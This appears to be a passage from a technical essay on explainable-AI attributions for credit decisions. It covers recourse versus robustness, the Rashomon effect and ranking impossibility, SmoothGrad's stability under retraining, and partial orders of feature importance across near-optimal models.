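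A continuous score that is zero at one input is also close to zero at nearby inputs. If the score is $L$-Lipschitz, its absolute value is smaller than $m$ for everyone within a distance $m/L$ of that input. A bank that reports the gradient $2x$ rounded to one decimal place would show a zero to everyone within 0.025 of the parabola's lowest point, although the exact score fails only for a person at that point.

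A jump does less harm than "opposite advice" suggests, at least when people want a fixed decision. The distance to the nearest accepted input changes at most as fast as the input, even where the direction to that input jumps. By the triangle inequality, an applicant who headed for the target of a neighbour at distance $r$ would travel at most $2r$ farther than necessary. The two people in the disc who get opposite advice face almost the same effort, and either could follow the other's advice by moving at most 0.004 farther than necessary, if they can move slightly farther than 1. Similar people therefore have similar prospects even when their instructions differ. This conclusion depends on distance measuring effort correctly. If saving £1,000 is much harder for someone than earning it, two targets at the same distance may require different amounts of effort.

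Fokkema and colleagues conclude that when an explanation is meant to help people change a decision, recourse should take priority, with robustness kept wherever possible. That seems right for a single applicant, because advice can still work if it differs from what a similar applicant receives, while a score of zero gives the applicant nothing to act on.

### Explanations of a different form

Reading the scores as a direction is a choice, which Fokkema's dissertation, *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), presents as one interpretation of the ambiguous word "importance". For the parabola, the score $\phi(x) = x + 10$ is continuous, and a reader who knows the rule "below 10 go left, otherwise go right" always gets good advice. Bilodeau and colleagues, who treat recourse as a hypothesis to test, allow any rule of this kind. The advice still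 switches abruptly at $x = 0$, but the jump is now in the rule for reading the scores rather than in the scores themselves.

A more promising suggestion from Fokkema and colleagues is to report a set of options instead of one direction. On the parabola, a person near $x = 0$ would learn that either direction works. Fokkema and colleagues expect robustness to be easier to satisfy when the method reports sets and continuity is defined to suit them.

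Much depends on which options the set includes. If it contains only those within reach, it can still change abruptly. At $x = 0.75$ with $\delta = 2$, moving left leads to a single solution, $y = -1.25$, and at 0.76 that solution disappears. The set satisfies upper hemi-continuity, a weaker condition that lets options vanish suddenly but not appear far from the existing ones. The set of all solutions, reachable or not, is

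$$\{\,y : |y| \ge \sqrt{x^2 + 1}\,\},$$

and its edges never move faster than $x$ does. Reporting this set and letting applicants judge what they can manage gives both continuity and recourse. It also spares the bank from guessing each applicant's $\delta$.

However, a set of options is harder to communicate than a single option. For a person at the centre of the disc, the nearest exits form a circle, and with 20 features there may be far too many options to list. If the bank picks one option from each set, it is using an attribution method again, and the theorem applies to the result.

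They also suggest explaining the decision with new features in which the model is linear. The disc model $\|x\|^2 - 1$ is linear in $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. At the centre, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero, but the scores for their squares are positive, so the advice is to move away from the centre in any direction. This advice is continuous because the person receiving it chooses the direction.

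Transformed features help only if people know how to act on them. For example, any model is linear in the single feature $z = f(x)$, but the resulting advice is to get a higher score, which is continuous but doesn't tell people how to do it. "Increase the contrast between yourself and the background" is good advice for the profile pictures because anyone can see several ways to do it. People probably wouldn't know how to change a feature from deep inside a bank's neural network.

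### When many people follow the advice

Recourse sensitivity applies to advice given to one person under a fixed model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when many rejected applicants act on their recommendations. Their new features can shift the data, and a model refitted to that data may have a different decision boundary. Applicants who followed the advice may then still be rejected, even if the advice was good under the original model.

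Even when recourse succeeds, offering it can harm the system as a whole, as Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) find in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*. Their experiments on simulated and real data support this finding, and they conclude that recourse as currently conceived is not reliably beneficial. This weakens the case for always putting recourse ahead of robustness. A bank that cares about the accuracy of its decisions needs to know whether following its advice makes people more likely to repay or only more likely to be accepted.

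## Scores and rankings that survive retraining

When a bank retrains its credit model on the same records with a new random seed, the predictions may hardly change while the features' attribution scores do. In this section, robustness means stability under retraining. Fidelity means that a feature ranking agrees with the attribution scores of the model it describes, except in the discussion of SmoothGrad, where it means closeness to the plain gradient.

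### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Suppose the outcome is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. Compare the models

$$1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2.$$

Each model is wrong by half the difference between the two features, so its mean squared error is $0.5(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.98$, that is 0.01, while the outcome's variance is 3.96. Both models are almost perfect, but the first relies three times as heavily on $x_1$ as on $x_2$, and the reverse is true of the second. If the features were uncorrelated, the error would be 0.5, a quarter of the outcome's variance, which would be reason to reject both models.

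More generally, let the true weights be $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The best model that gives both features the same weight has an extra squared error of

$$\frac{(\beta_1 - \beta_2)^2(1-\rho)}{2},$$

and any model that reverses their order has more. Reversing the order is therefore cheap when the features are highly correlated, when they matter about equally, or both.

Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose training loss is at most some tolerance $\epsilon$. According to theoretical work summarized in *VAR* (2025), noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets, and several good models remain indistinguishable on any finite dataset. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), the importance of two features ranged from zero to the highest of any feature across near-optimal decision trees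 for the same data.

### No ranking can agree with models that disagree

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings by overall importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP score over many inputs. The score $\phi_j(f)$ is then one number for the whole model. They sort the features into groups of correlated ones. A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for every two features $j$ and $k$ in the same group, it contains models $f$ and $f'$ with

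$$\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f').$$

A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher score for that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model. It is complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one that requires scores to add up to the output.

If the Rashomon property holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The property gives two models, $f$ and $f'$, where $f$ scores feature $j$ above feature $k$ and $f'$ scores $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking must put one of these features ahead of the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order contradicts the scores of one model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

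Completeness is redundant in this proof. Fidelity, as Caraker and colleagues define it, already requires the ranking to order every pair with unequal scores. Since $f$ and $f'$ order $j$ and $k$ oppositely, no stable ranking can be faithful to both models, and one that ties $j$ and $k$ is faithful to neither. If fidelity instead requires only that the ranking never reverse a model's order, the proof does need completeness, and dropping it to allow ties resolves the conflict.

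In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues call the core result "trivially impossible" to escape, since a constant ranking can't agree with conflicting models. The substantial question is when the Rashomon property holds, which they answer with a symmetry argument. Suppose that swapping features $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that the class contains a swapped version of each of its models. The swapped version is exactly as accurate as the original and has the scores of $j$ and $k$ exchanged. Any model with unequal scores for $j$ and $k$ therefore forms, with its swapped version, the pair that the property requires. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, each order is equally likely on fresh data, and any fixed order contradicts half of the models.

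#### How often the order switches

Real features are rarely exact duplicates. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data, using boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 were ranked in the less common order in 48 percent of the models. For another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, the figure was only 2 percent, because one feature was clearly more important. On data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking. Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable, as the formula for reversals implies.

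In a survey of 77 public datasets with 20 models each, 68 percent of the datasets had at least one pair of correlated features whose order switched in more than a tenth of the models. Caraker and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the survey can also count stable pairs as unstable. They calculate that a pair that truly switches in 5 percent of models crosses the threshold 7.5 percent of the time, and one such pair is enough for the whole dataset to count. Datasets with many features have many pairs, and 93 percent of those with at least 20 features counted as unstable.

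Some methods also give different scores on two runs with the same model because they sample at random. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) measures how far down a ranking the order can be trusted despite this randomness. In Caraker and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, resampling alone made 11 percent of pairs unstable, while retraining made 87 percent unstable.

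#### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theory contains 305 theorems and lemmas and uses 16 axioms. The core theorem uses none of the axioms and takes the Rashomon property as its hypothesis. Writing the theory in Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

The numerical results for boosted trees need axioms about how training works. Together these imply that the dominant feature in a correlated group gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the score of each of the others, because the trees split on it that much more often. At $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio of splits is 5.26. In the paper's experiments, the measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that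 real trees satisfy them.

### A weak bound on stability

Caraker and colleagues also bound how similar two models' rankings can be. Let $P$ be the number of features and $m$ the size of a correlated group. If different features dominate the group in the two models, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is at most

$$1 - \frac{3m^2}{P^3 - P}.$$

The Spearman correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(P^3 - P)$, where $d$ is a feature's change in rank. In the paper's account of boosting, one feature ranks first in its group of $m$, and the other $m-1$ are tied, so each gets the average of their positions. The first feature is $m/2$ places ahead of that average. When the top feature changes from $j$ to $k$, $j$ falls $m/2$ places and $k$ rises $m/2$ places. The squared changes add up to $m^2/2$, and substituting this sum into the formula gives the bound.

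With ten features, the bound is about 0.99 for a group of two and 0.70 for a group of ten. With 30 features and a group of two, it is above 0.999. So the bound excludes very little. Two rankings of ten features that differ only in the order of their top two have a correlation of about 0.99, but an applicant who hears only the main reason for a refusal would get a different reason from each.

Actual stability can be far below the bound. If ten interchangeable features are ranked in a random order after each retraining, the average correlation between two rankings is 0, while the bound is 0.70.

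The paper's main theorem restates the bound as a limit on the average correlation between two retrained models, which is not quite right when all the features form one group. With $m = P = 10$, the same feature ranks first in both models one time in ten. If the other features are tied, as they are under the axioms, the rankings agree perfectly in those cases, and the average correlation is 0.73.

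### Averaging over an ensemble

According to the main theorem, exactly two families of methods are possible. One explains a single model, which gives a faithful and complete ranking that may change when the model is retrained. The other averages the scores of $M$ independently trained models and reports ties between interchangeable features, which gives a stable but incomplete ranking.

A fixed alphabetical ranking belongs to neither family. It is stable and complete, but it disagrees with half of the models on each pair of twins. Single-model rankings disagree with other models at the same rate, so alphabetical order does at least as well on the theorem's three measures. The proof dismisses such rankings as suboptimal but doesn't show that they are impossible. Nobody would accept alphabetical order as an explanation, because it ignores the model, but the three measures don't capture this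 flaw.

Averaging works well for features that differ in expected importance, because the variance of an average score falls as $1/M$ and the gap between the features becomes clear. For exact twins, the two averages approach the same value. However, they almost never coincide in a random ensemble of finite size, and each feature is equally likely to be slightly ahead, however large $M$ is. Caraker and colleagues prove exact ties only for balanced ensembles, in which each feature of a group leads equally often. In practice, a separate rule has to turn small gaps into ties. They suggest the statistic

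$$Z = \frac{|\text{average difference in scores}|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across models, with a tie whenever $Z$ is below 1.96. For exact twins, this rule still announces an order about 5 percent of the time.

Averaging can work slowly, as the two tumour measurements show. Their order switched in 45 percent of single models, 45 percent of ensembles of ten, 30 percent of ensembles of 25 and none of the ensembles of 50. Caraker and colleagues conclude that averaging had found the true order. The last figure is doubtful because they had trained only 50 models, so any ensembles of 50 drawn without repeats would be identical. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to bring the rate for this pair down to 5 percent. The average gap was only about 0.15 standard deviations, which makes $Z$ about 1.06 for 50 models, so by their rule the two features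 should be tied.

### SmoothGrad and changes in the training data

Smoothing the scores of one model would take much less compute than averaging, which requires training many models. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia study whether SmoothGrad, which steadies scores when the input changes, also steadies them when the training data change.

They compare two training sets $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples that differ in a single example. For a network trained on $S$, let $D(S)$ be the distance between its scores at $x$ and the average scores over all possible training sets. The stability error is the largest value of

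$$\mathbb{E}\,[D(S) - D(S')]$$

over all such pairs and all inputs, where the expectation is over the randomness of training.

This definition misses some obvious instability. Suppose each training run returns the scores $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ with equal probability. The average is $(1/2,1/2)$, and every run is equally far from it, so the stability error is zero even though the scores reverse half the time. The proof establishes somewhat more than the definition requires, because it bounds how far apart two training runs drift when they make the same random choices, but it doesn't cover a change of seed.

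Ye and Farnia prove an upper bound on SmoothGrad's stability error that shrinks with more noise, in proportion to

$$\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta c)},$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss changes and $c/t$ is the largest allowed step size at step $t$ of training. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by 29 percent. If $\beta c = 9$, it lowers the bound by only 7 percent.

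The noise helps because SmoothGrad can be computed from outputs alone. By Stein's lemma,

$$\phi_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[z\,f(x+z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the outputs of two models differ by at most $\eta$ at every noisy input, their SmoothGrad scores differ by at most about $0.80\,\eta/\sigma$, however different their gradients are. For $\eta = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, this bound is about 0.08.

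But retrained models usually agree only on inputs that resemble the data. The models $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ agree when the two features are nearly equal, and SmoothGrad's noise makes them unequal. Smoothing doesn't reduce the disagreement, since SmoothGrad returns $(1.5, 0.5)$ for one model and $(0.5, 1.5)$ for the other at every noise level $\sigma$. The stability error in Ye and Farnia's theorem does vanish as $\sigma$ grows, because they rescale large noisy inputs before passing them to the network. This keeps the outputs bounded, so with enough noise both models' scores agree because they shrink to zero.

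#### Two upper bounds

Ye and Farnia's bound on the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed scores, is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. The bound requires an activation function whose slope changes gradually, so it does not hold at the kink in $|x|$.

A falling upper limit on instability and a rising upper limit on infidelity suggest a trade-off but don't prove one, because the actual errors may stay the same, as they do for linear models without the rescaling.

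The difference between two models' SmoothGrad scores is a blurred version of the difference between their gradients. The Fourier argument used earlier for gradient matching therefore shows that the total squared size of the score difference over all inputs, if finite, never grows with $\sigma$, while the total squared gradient-matching error never shrinks. These totals give unrealistic inputs the same weight as realistic ones, so experiments on real images are still needed.

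#### Networks trained on different images

Retraining a network for every replaced example would take too long, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on training sets that shared no images. This change is much larger than the theorem covers and closer to what happens when an organization collects new data. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more noise brought the two networks' scores closer together but moved them further from the unsmoothed scores.

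Distances also fall when scores shrink, so two other measures are more informative. Structural similarity compares the visual patterns of two maps. Overlap is the number of pixels that rank in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number that rank in the top 500 of at least one. The table covers two ResNet-50 networks, each trained on 500,000 ImageNet pictures, before and after smoothing with $\sigma$ at 15 percent of the range of pixel values.

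| Method | Structural similarity | Overlap of top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| GradCAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for gradients, but only to 0.122, which means that the two networks share about 109 of their top 500 pixels. It also raised the overlap between networks with different architectures, from 0.025 to 0.068 for the gradient maps of a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. The experiments show that the trade-off occurs in ordinary networks and that smoothing leaves most of the disagreement in place.

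### When scores ought to change

If two models rely on different features, accurate scores for them must differ. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) makes this a principle called model relativism, under which explanations should show how models that perform alike differ, and should match only when the models decide in the same way. By that standard, the ensemble's tie is the faulty explanation, because the average of $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ is $(1,1)$, which is wrong for whichever of the two models the bank uses.

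Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the scores are for. An engineer who wants to know why a network misread an X-ray needs the scores for that network, regardless of what another network would have relied on. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about tumours can't rely on a ranking that is reversed by retraining with a new seed. Ye and Farnia say that fidelity is required for debugging, while discovery requires stability. Caraker and colleagues likewise distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns. For debugging, they recommend the single model's scores with a warning about instability.

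One theorem concerns audits that test whether a model relies more on a stand-in for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode, or on a correlated feature of similar importance. Across training runs, either result is equally likely, and the paper concludes that audits of a single model are unreliable. But auditors who examine the deployed model don't retrain it, so they will all get the same scores if they use the same data and the same attribution method, computed exactly. The result is random only if each auditor trains a separate model.

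Their simulated lender is a harder case. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal would have varied across the 25 models. Each reason may correctly describe the model that produced it, but the reason an applicant receives depends on an arbitrary choice of model. A lender could therefore pick the model with the most presentable reasons.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk explanation hackability. To measure it, the paper takes the feature that is in the top $k$ for the largest share of near-optimal models and subtracts that share from 100 percent. The result is zero whenever all the models have one top-$k$ feature in common, even if they disagree about all the others, so a low value doesn't rule out the manipulation.

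Averaging over seeds is also not enough to learn about the data. Models trained on the same records share the chance patterns in that sample, and models trained with the same algorithm share its biases. Agreement among them can therefore overstate how much the data support a ranking.

### Comparisons that all good models share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep only the statements on which every model in the Rashomon set agrees. For a prediction at $x$, feature $i$ ranks no higher than feature $j$ if

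$$|\phi_i(h,x)| \le |\phi_j(h,x)| \quad \text{for every model } h \text{ in the Rashomon set}.$$

The method first removes features whose scores are positive in some good models and negative in others. It then ranks the remaining features in a partial order, which leaves a pair undecided when good models disagree about it. This order never contradicts the ranking in any good model, and it stays the same when retraining produces another model from the same set. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues allows this because the ranking is incomplete.

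Requiring all models to agree keeps the order consistent, whereas majority voting can produce a cycle. If three models rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A.

Laberge and colleagues compare the partial order with averaging, using five neural networks trained on artificial data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play exactly symmetric roles. At an input where the two features are equal, the average model gave $x_2$ a score of 4.65 and $x_1$ a score of 3.90, a difference with no basis in the true function. Four of the networks ranked $x_2$ higher, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked $x_1$ higher. The partial order placed both features above $x_3$ but did not rank them against each other. It dropped $x_4$, which has no effect on the outcome, because the networks disagreed about the sign of its score.

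The averaged rankings preserve every ordering in the partial order, provided that every averaged model belongs to the Rashomon set. If every model gives $j$ at least as large a score as $i$, and the signs are consistent, the averages keep that order. Averaging only adds orderings for pairs on which good models disagree.

For linear models, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid, and the range of any weighted sum of the model's weights has an exact formula. For the two correlated features at the start of this section, models with an extra squared error of at most $e$ have weights that differ by

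$$(\beta_1 - \beta_2) \pm \sqrt{\frac{2e}{1-\rho}}.$$

With equal true weights, $\rho = 0.98$ and $e = 0.01$, the difference ranges from −1 to 1, and the models $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ reach the two ends. The first feature is sure to keep the larger weight after retraining only if its true weight exceeds the second's by more than 1. With uncorrelated features and the same tolerance, a difference of more than 0.14 is enough.

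The number of statements the method can make therefore depends on the tolerance. Laberge and colleagues plot the number of surviving statements against the tolerance and choose a bend in the curve, so that their statements don't fail as soon as the tolerance rises slightly. In a model of house prices, they allowed an extra error of 200 dollars, which they considered negligible for houses costing between 50,000 and 500,000 dollars. The predicted price of the cheapest house still ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars across the models within this tolerance. In every model, the main reasons for its low price were its poor overall quality and small first floor. Having no garage lowered the price in some models but not in others, although the best-fitting model gave that feature a clearly negative score.

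Laberge and colleagues had first removed one feature from each highly correlated pair, so this example did not include the hardest case. If they had kept both features, more comparisons would probably have stayed undecided.

Other methods report how much a feature's importance varies instead of ranking features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes several, including model class reliance and Rashomon importance distributions. Model class reliance gives a feature's smallest and largest importance across the good models, and Rashomon importance distributions also account for changes in the data. A range gives a researcher some idea of how strongly the good models disagree, which an undecided pair of features doesn't.

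A partial order can also help someone understand one deployed model. If that model belongs to the Rashomon set, every comparison in the partial order is true of it. The bank could report the model's own scores and mark the comparisons that hold in all the other good models, so an applicant can see which reasons depend on the bank's choice of model.
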